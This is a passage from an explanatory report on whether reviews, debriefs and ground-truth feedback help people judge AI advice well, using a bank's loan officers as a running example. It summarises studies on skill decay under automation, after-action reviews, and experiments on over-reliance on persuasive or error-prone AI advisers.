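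Scores can make this worse. According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, grading radiologists' errors led to under-reporting, and departments that switched to discussing cases for learning saw more errors reported. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar problem with monitoring how people oversee AI. Once a measure such as the override rate becomes a target, people can improve it without improving their judgement, and managers may use the data to assess staff. A review becomes a formality if people can't admit mistakes without being punished.

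Too many examples of AI failure might cause blanket distrust. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI was wrong in 145 of its 319 disagreements with consultants, or 45%. But the two agreed on 84.1% of readings, so those errors were only about 7% of all readings. A team that discussed only disagreements could greatly overestimate how often the AI fails.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* gives a more extreme example. The AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans, often over the size or location of a nodule, and the specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the report in all but two of them. Radiologists who reviewed those cases might reasonably start ignoring the AI and then miss the rare warning that matters.

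ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an article about de Véricourt and Gurkan's research, points out that people may keep overruling an AI because their circumstances have prevented them from learning how good it is, rather than out of prejudice. Reviewing a fair sample of cases that includes the AI's successes could increase their trust.

### Why better tools can leave people less prepared

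Even if reviews keep officers alert, they may not keep them skilled. Maintaining skill takes time and money, and Gan and Gan's model, published in September 2026, shows why an organisation might spend less on it as its tools improve.

In the model, staff look for a particular kind of error with help from an automated checker. Their evidence comes from basic information that anyone could use, their own skill, and the checker. Each source adds to *d′*², the square of the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, staff catch an error with probability Φ(*d′* − 1.645), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion.

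Skill fades over time unless practice or training replaces it. The organisation knows this, and also knows that the checker will sometimes stop working. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checkers:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
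|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

All of these percentages come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose to illustrate the mechanism. Nobody has measured a fall from 99.3% to 21.5% in a real organisation.

This happens because skill adds less to detection as the checker gets stronger. If the staff with the strongest checker had as much skill as those with the weakest, the formula above implies that the extra skill would improve detection by less than 1 percentage point while the checker worked. The same amount of skill adds about 33 points alongside the weakest checker. As checkers get stronger, practice therefore stops being worth the effort, except as insurance against a checker failure.

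The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because a stronger checker still means fewer missed errors overall. Over a long period with occasional checker failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. It has more incentive to let skill fade if someone else bears part of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. The result depends on skill and automation being substitutes. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and improving those could give an organisation more reason to maintain expertise.

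If Gan and Gan are right, urging officers to think harder would not address the cause, because the bank would still have little reason to pay for practice. Reviewing the bank's decision to automate, rather than individual officers' judgement, might address it. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from Santander's AI Lab, recommends scoring the loss of expertise before automating a role and re-evaluating the decision every quarter.

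Other economic models predict a loss of skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) assumes that AI help replaces effort, which lowers skill in the long run. In *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), a worker who uses AI at intensity *u*, on a scale from 0 to 1, gradually moves towards 1 − *u* of their potential skill. Someone who uses AI half the time would end up with half the skill they could have had.

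A manager who foresees all this may still adopt the AI because the gains come before the losses. With the inputs from one of Caosun and Aral's examples and the AI's own contribution set at 1, output rises by about 11% and then settles about 2% below its original level, while skill falls by 12.5%. A review of output alone would miss most of the decline. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses the same equations and assumes that managers plan only three years ahead, and so care less than workers about later losses.

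Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, distinguish the quality of an AI's work from how often it fails. More reliable AI reduces the need for human backup but gives people fewer failures to learn from. In their model, keeping staff involved can therefore be most worthwhile when the AI is moderately reliable.

### Whether discussing past cases counts as practice

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates the minimum share of work people must do themselves to keep their skill. This share is *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*), where *γ* is the rate at which skill fades, *φ* the rate at which people learn from AI failures and *π* the share of cases in which the AI fails. With Bauer's inputs, it comes to 75% of cases in software development, where the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% in radiology, where it fails 10%. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, picked the inputs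 to fit published research rather than estimating them from records of people losing skill.

These high figures are based on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct AI output. If they learn half as much from it as from a failure, the requirement for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. Bauer suspects the true fraction is much lower than half, but calls it the most valuable number to measure. It matters a lot for reviews, because the AI will have been right in most of the cases in a random sample.

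Gan and Gan accept simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises as practice in place of routine work, provided that people then do better on new cases. An ordinary discussion of old loans seems unlikely to have that effect. The officers already know the recommendation, the decision and perhaps the outcome, but they need to be able to notice a problem without knowing any of these. One officer may do most of the talking while the others listen. The 20 files are also only a tenth of a month's work, spread over the whole team.

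Some reviews come much closer to real practice at making judgements. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes a British company that reads scans remotely and periodically audits its work. Its auditors examined each brain scan before they looked at the original report and the AI's output, and none audited their own reports. The auditors therefore had to make their own diagnoses, but the radiologists whose work they checked got no practice from the audit.

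The lending team could do the same with old files by removing the recommendation and the outcome and having every officer reach a decision before the discussion starts. Gan and Gan suggest going further by holding staff to rules like those for reactor operators, including a regular unaided test. The test would have to be much larger than a monthly review, because even 100 files with errors and 100 without would be too few to detect the loss of skill their middle organisation could see in a single period.

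## Trials of structured reviews after the event

Researchers have tested debriefs far more often than reviews of AI-assisted decisions. *Debriefing*, an evidence summary from Australian Catholic University, is based on two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. One, published in 2013, covered 46 samples from 31 studies, totalling 2,136 people or teams. On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. The other, by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021), covered 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79.

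Most of this research comes from the armed forces and healthcare. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary written for US child welfare agencies, gives examples such as trainee paediatricians practising the resuscitation of newborns, soldiers on navigation exercises and factory teams going over a day's production. These people were reviewing their own work, not usually advice from a machine.

### How far to trust the averages

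Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, describe the 2013 result as a 25% improvement in performance. The figure refers to a change in rank, not a 25% increase in output. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with a debrief would beat about 75% of people without one, instead of 50%. If the lending officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations would raise their average accuracy by less than 3 points.

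Three samples had very large effects, of 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. Without them, the 2013 average falls to 0.54. The analysts found nothing in the studies' methods to explain these results, so they reported both averages. The lower one seems a safer guide to what an ordinary organisation could expect.

In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. But the 17 samples with a separate comparison group had a slightly larger average effect (0.72 against 0.63), which suggests that practice doesn't explain most of the improvement. Many studies did not assign people at random, though, and teams that hold debriefs may differ in other ways from teams that don't.

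The choice of measure made more difference. The average effect was 1.07 when someone rated performance subjectively and 0.58 when researchers used an objective measure, such as a simulator score. Raters who know that a team has held a debrief may expect it to improve and score it generously.

Only six of the 46 samples came from real work, and their average effect was 0.56. The other 40 came from simulations. QIC-WD's summary also notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training and calls for more research in workplaces. In a simulation, people can try the same kind of task again soon after the debrief, but a loan officer may not see another forged payslip for a year.

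Publication bias could have inflated both averages, because researchers are less likely to publish a trial that found no effect. The 2013 meta-analysis found only two unpublished studies, although their average effect was no smaller than that of the published studies. It would take 16 missing studies with no effect to pull the average below 0.5, and 108 to pull it below 0.2. So publication bias probably did not create the whole effect, but it could easily have exaggerated it. One null result outside the journals comes from Cradick's 2014 master's thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, which tested the method in student discussion groups and found that it did not improve performance overall.

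ACU rates the quality of the 2013 meta-analysis as modest because the underlying studies varied in quality and their results differed widely. It gives a lower rating to Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis, which found the larger average effect, because they did not analyse how much the results varied and their tests for publication bias gave mixed results.

### Which company reviews would qualify

The 2013 meta-analysis included a study only if its debriefs had all four elements that ACU lists. Many meetings that companies call reviews would not have met this requirement.

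| Element | What it requires | A lending review that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Active self-learning | People work out for themselves what happened and why | A manager reads out last month's errors while the officers listen |
| Developmental intent | The main purpose is to learn, without punishment | The results count towards the officers' bonuses |
| Specific events | People discuss particular decisions | The team talks about whether it trusts the AI too much in general |
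| Several information sources | People have more to go on than one person's memory | An officer writes a private diary about the month's decisions |

An officer can satisfy the last requirement without a meeting by comparing past decisions with an objective record, such as a log of the AI's recommendations and what happened to the loans. A monthly dashboard of override rates would not qualify, because it describes general performance and nobody has to examine a decision. Peer review like that in the Canadian radiology practice would not qualify either, at least for the radiologists who only received a grade.

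The case for developmental intent comes partly from research on staff appraisals. Tying pay or promotion to a rating makes people defensive and tends to make managers rate less accurately. But the meta-analysis did not test whether debriefs need all four elements, because it excluded every study that lacked one. The average of 0.67 may not apply to a review that affects bonuses, though such a review could still have an effect.

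The lending team's monthly meeting could meet all four requirements and still differ from the debriefs in these studies. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes and dealt with a recent event, and people usually had about three. The officers would be discussing 20 decisions, some a month old. The 2013 meta-analysis listed the time between an event and its review among the topics that needed more research. Ellis et al. (2014) also suggested research on how to fit systematic reflection into a busy working day.

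The two meta-analyses conflict on how to run a debrief. The numbers below are average effect sizes, and the right-hand column relies on the summaries by ACU and QIC-WD.

| Feature | 2013 meta-analysis | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | 0.75 with one, 0.25 without | Teams do better leading their own reviews; individuals do better with an expert |
| Structure | 0.69 if high, 0.54 if moderate, 0.32 if none | Makes little difference |
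| Video or other records | 0.66 with electronic aids, 0.62 without | Objective records help, though less when an expert leads an individual's review |
| Length | No clear relationship | More than 20 minutes is better, especially for individuals |

The evidence on facilitators is weaker than it first appears, because only two samples lacked one, and removing the three extreme results cuts the figure for facilitated debriefs from 0.75 to 0.53. The estimate for unstructured debriefs comes from a single study. The bank would have good reason to bring the original files and the AI's recommendations to the meeting, since officers may not remember them accurately. It is much less clear whether a manager should lead the discussion.

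Such comparisons can depend on a few extreme results. In another finding from 2013, debriefs meant to improve a team had an average effect of 1.20 when researchers measured the team's performance and 0.41 when they measured individuals. Two of the three extreme results were in the first group, and without them its average drops to 0.55, which weakens the apparent support for matching the measure to the purpose.

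### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Because the AI is usually right, most files in a random sample will record decisions that went well. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) tested whether discussing successes adds anything to discussing failures.

They studied 98 soldiers from two companies of an elite Israeli army unit during a navigation course. For each exercise, a soldier memorised a route and walked it alone, trying to reach about five points quickly without looking at a map. An experienced commander then reviewed the exercise with the soldier for about 15 minutes. In the second week, commanders of one company discussed only what had gone wrong, as usual. Commanders of the other company also asked which decisions had led to success. Davidi sat in on every review to check that the commanders followed the assigned method, and both companies spent about the same time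 on reviews.

Soldiers in both companies improved during the week. The companies' average scores did not differ significantly, but the company that also reviewed successes improved faster. The reported statistic for this difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the calculation treats the 76 soldiers as independent when the researchers had assigned only two companies. The army had placed soldiers in the companies at random, which makes the comparison fairer, but the companies had different commanders and trained a week apart. The army also refused to let any soldiers go without reviews, so the experiment cannot show whether reviews worked at all.

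Ellis and Davidi also interviewed ten soldiers from each company about the causes of one success and one failure. At first, soldiers in both companies mentioned more causes, and more links between them, for their failures than for their successes. This gap gradually closed over later interviews. People may need prompting to look for the causes of a success, which they seem to do unprompted after a failure.

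This could matter for AI-assisted decisions because a success may have been luck. If an officer accepted a good recommendation without opening the file, a meeting that covers only errors would miss that case. Ellis and Davidi make a similar point about work where mistakes have very serious consequences, such as running a nuclear plant. They argue that people can keep repeating a successful routine after conditions have changed, so they need to know why it works and when it would stop working.

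The soldiers had advantages that loan officers lack. They knew the same day whether they had reached each point, and they could try again on another route within days. They also had a strong reason to learn, because failing the final exam could mean dismissal from the unit.

### Whether the benefit lasts

Few debrief studies have followed people for long. Muñoz, Arthur and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts, using a computer simulation of a fire in a tall building. They randomly assigned students at a Chilean university to hold debriefs or not. Everyone completed five sessions. After each of the last four, students in the debrief group spent ten minutes answering questions in pairs about what they had intended, what had happened, which actions had helped or hindered them and what they would do next. The other students read unrelated literary passages. Both groups saw their scores,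 so the trial separated the effect of the review from the effect of being told the result. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the original 96 students returned and completed four more sessions in a similar building.

The debriefs had no detectable benefit. Students in the debrief group did not improve significantly faster during training. After the break, their scores fell by about 56 points more than the other group's, on scores of roughly 1,300, and then recovered slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Given the standard error, the true effect on the fall could range from 251 points worse to 139 points better, so a large protective effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The students also lost little skill, so there was little loss for the debriefs to prevent.

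Yet students in the debrief group were more confident that they had learned. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of what they had done and what to do next at 4.8 to 4.9 on average, against 4.4 to 4.5 in the other group. Students who rated their understanding higher improved faster during training, but their performance fell more sharply after the break. If the bank asked officers whether the monthly meetings had helped, it could get enthusiastic answers even if the officers' judgement had not improved.

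Muñoz and colleagues describe one earlier randomised trial with a more positive result. Morgan and colleagues (2009) found that anaesthetists who had a debrief after a simulated emergency scored 3.5% higher six to nine months later, while the scores of those who had no debrief did not change. The effect was small, but it came from a single practice session.

### Better performance without better judgement

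The 2013 meta-analysis included only measures of performance, such as simulator scores, staff records and ratings by experts or the participants themselves. Keiser and Arthur also included knowledge, teamwork and attitudes such as confidence. Neither average measures whether people became more sceptical of advice or better at telling good advice from bad.

The difference matters when the adviser is usually right. If reviews had led the lending team in the earlier example to accept every recommendation, its accuracy would have risen from 85% to 90%, but its over-reliance would have risen from 60% to 100%. The reviews would still have looked successful in a study of performance.

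Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* covered 91 studies and found that technology was common but seldom the main focus. People mostly used it to carry out the task they later discussed. To find out whether a review can help people notice an AI system's mistakes, researchers need to test reviews that focus on the AI's decisions.

### A debrief about an AI system

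Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran the closest experiment of this kind. They tested After-Action Review for AI, an adaptation of the US Army's method in which people review decisions made by an AI system. It has seven steps:

1. A facilitator defines the task and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
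4. The person assessing the AI identifies what actually happened.
5. The assessor explains why it happened.
6. The assessor records what to learn from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

Earlier studies of the method were qualitative. One found that the method could lead people to the higher levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, but the study had no comparison group, so it could not show that people assessed an AI better with the method than without it.

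Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken an AI class. They assigned each person by coin flip, with 33 in the review group and 32 in the comparison group. Participants watched an AI play a version of *StarCraft II* in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The game paused at two points, and everyone predicted the AI's next move before seeing it. They could then examine a diagram of the AI's reasoning, which showed some of the moves it had considered, the situations it expected to follow and its estimated chances of winning.

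The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the AI predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules of the game do not allow. In another, it predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of one type in the next round, although the opponent's only building for that type could produce just one per round. All ten faults had arisen naturally in the AI, but the researchers exaggerated nine to make them easier to notice.

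Both groups saw the same game and the same diagrams. When the AI made its move, the comparison group described what it had done. The review group also explained why they thought the AI had made that move and what they would change. The review group answered similar questions about every problem they found in the diagrams and could label each one. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely.

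A participant could earn two points for each fault, one for finding where it was and one for describing it. In the study, *recall* is the share of the 20 available points that a participant earned. *Precision* compares the points earned with the most that the participant's reports could have earned, so it falls when a participant reports things that are not among the ten faults or reports the same fault twice.

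| | Review group | Comparison group | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | 1.12 |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.51 |

More people in the review group than in the comparison group found each of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues say that reviewers were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The review group scored about three times as many points as the comparison group.

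The improvement in precision is important because people can find more faults just by reporting more. The review group filed about seven more reports per person than the comparison group and earned about three more points. That is 0.44 points for each extra report, compared with about 0.25 points per report in the comparison group. The extra reports were better than the comparison group's, so the review group was not merely more willing to object. The evidence for improved precision is weaker than for recall, because the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046) and was not significant for either type of fault on its own.

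### How much this says about reviewing AI advice

Khanna and colleagues hoped to help people decide when to rely on an AI, but participants watched the AI play against another AI and never had to accept or reject a recommendation. The experiment therefore didn't measure over-reliance or under-reliance. The researchers also didn't ask participants to say which parts of the diagrams were sound, so they couldn't calculate how often people would have rejected good reasoning. They would need that rate to work out sensitivity and criterion as described earlier.

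The researchers had also told participants that the AI would lose and that their main task was to find problems in what it did. They encouraged people to report anything suspicious, saying, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." A loan officer, by contrast, has an AI that is usually right and a queue of applications to get through. The experiment shows that structured questions can help people who are already looking for faults, but not whether a review would make them start looking.

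The faults were also unusually easy to find. Many broke the rules of the game, so someone could spot them by counting troops or comparing numbers in the diagram. An unwise loan recommendation may contain no contradiction. The bank's system may also show only a recommendation and a score, so the officers would have no reasoning to examine.

Even with these advantages, the review group earned less than a quarter of the available points. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short, which seems plausible, since some participants wrote in their labels that they had run out of time. A monthly meeting would be even shorter of time. Participants in this experiment could spend up to 40 minutes on a single decision, and at that pace the lending team's 20 files would take more than 13 hours to review.

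Extra time may also explain part of the result. The review group spent significantly longer on both decisions, perhaps because they had more questions to answer. Participants did not report a significantly heavier workload with the review, although 14 of the 65 did not complete the workload questionnaire.

The treatment also combined questions about causes and changes, labels for the problems and a fixed way of working through the diagram. Any one of these could have produced most of the effect. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling helped people to notice patterns. Those who used labels about AI concepts, such as "bad prediction", tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.54). But people who already understood the faults better would have found it easier to give them meaningful labels, so the labels may not have caused the higher scores.

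Participants worked alone during the task, even when they shared a video call, and attended only one session, so the experiment lacked the discussion and repetition that define a retrospective. It also did not test whether the review group were better at judging the AI's next decision without the questions in front of them. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing the questions while judging, which is a different intervention from a meeting about past decisions.

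The bank could run a closer test by having officers review old recommendations using these steps, then giving them new files, some with bad recommendations, to decide without prompts. If they caught more bad recommendations without rejecting more good ones, the review would have improved their judgement. If they caught more only while answering the questions, the bank would do better to build the questions into the original decision.

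### Newer systems for reviewing AI work

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, give people more to review than a single recommendation does. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who used such agents at least weekly watched a replay of a finished task, judged whether the agent had succeeded and explained their reasoning, then did a related task. The study compared a chat interface with one that laid out the agent's work as a workflow. Because participants reviewed the agent's work in both conditions, the study compares ways of presenting that work for review and cannot show whether reviewing it makes people better judges of later work.

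*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, that is closer to a traditional debrief. The tool is for people who work with an AI partner in the game *Minecraft*. After the pair try to build a house, the person can replay synchronised videos of what each of them saw, with markers where the AI made decisions. The person can also ask a GPT-4 chatbot why the AI acted as it did. The chatbot answers from a log of the AI's actions and a description of how the AI makes decisions. For example, someone who notices the AI still chopping wood when the pair already had enough to finish the house might ask what stage of its plan the AI was following.

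Gu and colleagues do not report testing this tool on people. They propose an experiment in which participants would build a house three times, with or without the tool after each attempt. The researchers would sometimes make the AI misperceive something, choose badly or carry out an action incorrectly, to see whether participants noticed. This would address two of the gaps in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, because participants would work with the AI and have several chances to apply what they had learned.

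The design has its own risk, since the person must rely on one AI system to explain another. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 user study of a similar system for robots, whose explanations were clear but not consistently accurate. If the chatbot gives a plausible but wrong reason for a mistake, people could leave the review with more confidence in the AI and a worse understanding of when it fails. The planned experiment would need to measure whether people can spot new errors, as well as whether the house gets built faster.

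## Experiments on learning whether the AI was right

In a monthly review, loan officers can learn whether the AI's advice was correct, which they rarely find out while working through applications. This ground-truth feedback is useful only if people then rely more on a system that keeps being right and less on one that keeps being wrong. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether people do this. In most of them, participants received the feedback within moments of each decision, far sooner than a bank could provide it.

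### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with preregistered hypotheses. People first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

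The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so they controlled how often it was right. In the first four conversations it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the person's original answer. The table gives the share of people who switched to the model's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
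|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they followed a model with a good record more than one with a bad record. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same conversations without feedback, and the model's record made no difference. A model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 89% of them.

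Persuasion was easy in those two experiments because the last question was one the student had felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Experiment 3 made persuasion harder by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). On that question, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned students to feedback or no feedback at random, which they had not done across the first two experiments. With feedback, 67% gave in to an adviser with a perfect record and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that is not statistically significant, so those students showed no sign of telling the two advisers apart.

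Instead of a conversation, about half of the 420 students in Experiment 3 saw one line naming an answer as correct, which is closer to what a lending system displays. These hints were much less persuasive than the conversations, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source with a good record and 6% followed one from a source with a bad record. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

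### How good news can increase over-reliance

In Experiment 3, the model was wrong on the last question for everyone, so following its advice there was over-reliance. The model had been right on every earlier question, and its mistake misled 38% of the students who had received no feedback and 67% of those who had. Jones and colleagues did not plan a test of this difference, but each group had at least 39 people, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Learning that the model had always been right seems to have made people more likely to be misled by its first mistake.

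An honest review of a good lending system would mostly show that the system was right. The review could therefore make the bank's decisions more accurate but also lead its officers to over-rely on the system more, as in the earlier example of a team that accepts every recommendation.

Feedback also did little to help students judge a particular piece of advice. On the last question in Experiment 1, the model's argument persuaded 82% of students when it was for a wrong answer and 76% when it was for a right one, not a significant difference. Students had learned how far to trust the model in general. In signal detection terms, their criterion had shifted, but there was little sign that their sensitivity had improved.

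People were harder to mislead when they were surer of the right answer. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% sure of the right one, but 60% of those who were 90% sure. This is a reason to care about officers' unaided skill even if feedback works well.

In a questionnaire after Experiment 2, students without feedback rated the always-right model as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), although they had followed both equally. An officer could likewise tell a review meeting that the AI has been unreliable lately and still keep accepting its recommendations.

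The models in these experiments were used to persuade people, and their track records were extreme. Loan officers would need far more than five results to distinguish a lending system that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

### Feedback with money attached

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people seven reasoning problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult. They secretly randomized whether the chatbot gave the correct answer or the obvious wrong one on each problem. In their first study, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

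Their third study, with 450 people, tested whether incentives and feedback would help. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither incentives nor feedback. Everyone also did one problem without the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers followed, when consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
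| Right AI answers rejected, when consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with no AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who received pay and feedback followed fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer right ones, unlike the lending team in the earlier example. Sensitivity, calculated with the same formula, rises from about 0.3 to 1.2.

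They probably achieved this by thinking harder about the problems. The chatbot erred at random, so they couldn't use its record to tell which answers were wrong, and they also did much better on the problem without AI. Even so, they got only 45.5% right when the AI was wrong, about 19 percentage points below their score without AI.

Shaw and Nave gave people pay and feedback together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied pay on its own. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because their AI nearly always got these wrong. People could decline to answer. In the paid groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

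Pay made a small difference. In a study of 843 people, it raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% among those who could ask the AI. With pay, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, rather than 5.3. In another study, where the advice appeared automatically, pay raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

Even when paid, people with AI were much less willing to admit that they didn't know. Among the 843 participants, people without AI declined 32% of questions when unpaid and 41% when paid, while people with AI declined 2% and 8%. For a loan officer, declining would mean asking for more documents or referring the file to a colleague, which a count of right and wrong decisions could easily miss.

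The tasks were too different for us to conclude that feedback caused most of the effect in Shaw and Nave's study. Trying harder can help someone solve a reasoning problem, but it won't tell them the colour of a uniform in a film they have forgotten.

### Beliefs that do not move

Some people appear to ignore the feedback they receive. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did 30 tasks each, covering grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every task, they saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their rating did not change.

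Biswas and colleagues compared these answers with the results of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose someone starts with a belief *p* that the AI will be right, held as firmly as if they had already seen *S* of its answers. After *c* correct answers and *f* errors, the belief should be (*Sp* + *c*)/(*S* + *c* + *f*). With *p* at 80% and *S* at 10, one correct answer should raise the belief to about 82%, and one error should lower it to about 73%.

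On average, people's stated beliefs changed about half as much as the formula implies. Among only the answers that changed, the figure was about 95%. The average therefore combines many answers that didn't change with a smaller number that changed by roughly the right amount. But leaving out the unchanged answers makes people look more responsive, so the 95% figure doesn't show that those people were learning well.

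People who left their number unchanged may still have changed their belief slightly. In the example above, a correct answer should move the belief by less than 2 points, and few people would bother to adjust a slider by so little. People were less likely to change their number after the AI was right than after it was wrong, even allowing for how surprising the result was. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish real inertia from rounding or fatigue in their data.

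Rounding doesn't explain everything. Some people never changed their estimate within any of the three tasks, though the results they saw were just as surprising as those the others saw. By the end, their estimates missed the AI's actual accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for everyone else.

Biswas and colleagues suggest testing cumulative summaries of the AI's performance and prompts to reflect on it. A review could provide both. Seeing twenty results on one page might change an officer's opinion of the AI even if seeing them one at a time would not, but nobody in this experiment received a summary.

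### Losing faith in a good system

The opposite risk is that people stop using a good system after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became reluctant to use it, even when it outperformed a human forecaster. Jones and colleagues cite that paper alongside a 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues on "algorithm appreciation", in which people trust computers too readily. Both happen, so it matters in practice how a review would affect people who already trust computers too much or too little.

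Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues compared an AI adviser with a human one. Nobody told participants which they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. By the end, an AI that had been right half the time persuaded 55%, while one with a perfect record persuaded 90%. A human adviser's record made no significant difference.

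People therefore lost more trust in the AI after its mistakes than in a person after theirs, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. But they had trusted the AI much more at first, and they still followed the error-prone AI about as often as an equally error-prone human. Losing trust was also the right response, since an adviser that is right half the time on two-choice questions is no better than guessing. To test for algorithm aversion, researchers would need an AI that is much better than the people it advises but occasionally makes a visible mistake.

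Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used a task closer to professional work. They asked 20 doctors to diagnose 30 invented patients each from a list of symptoms. For each patient, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, could change their minds and then learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI out of ten. The AI was right about 71% of the time, and the doctors on their own were right 74% of the time.

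Even though the doctors saw the correct answer after every case, they still made errors by trusting the AI too much or too little. When they and the AI disagreed, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. These are correlations in a small sample, and the researchers pooled cases across doctors, so a few doctors who distrusted AI throughout could account for much of the low-trust figure. In that case, the feedback may not have caused it.

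Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to correct the errors in experiments with doctors and with members of the public answering science questions. When someone's trust was low, the AI added reasons in support of its answer, which reduced wrongful rejections by 13% to 31%. When trust was high, it added reasons why it might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Always giving everyone the same kind of explanation helped less.

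By analogy, a manager could show each officer cases that contradict their own habit, instead of giving everyone the same list of AI failures.

### Late results and the wrong lesson

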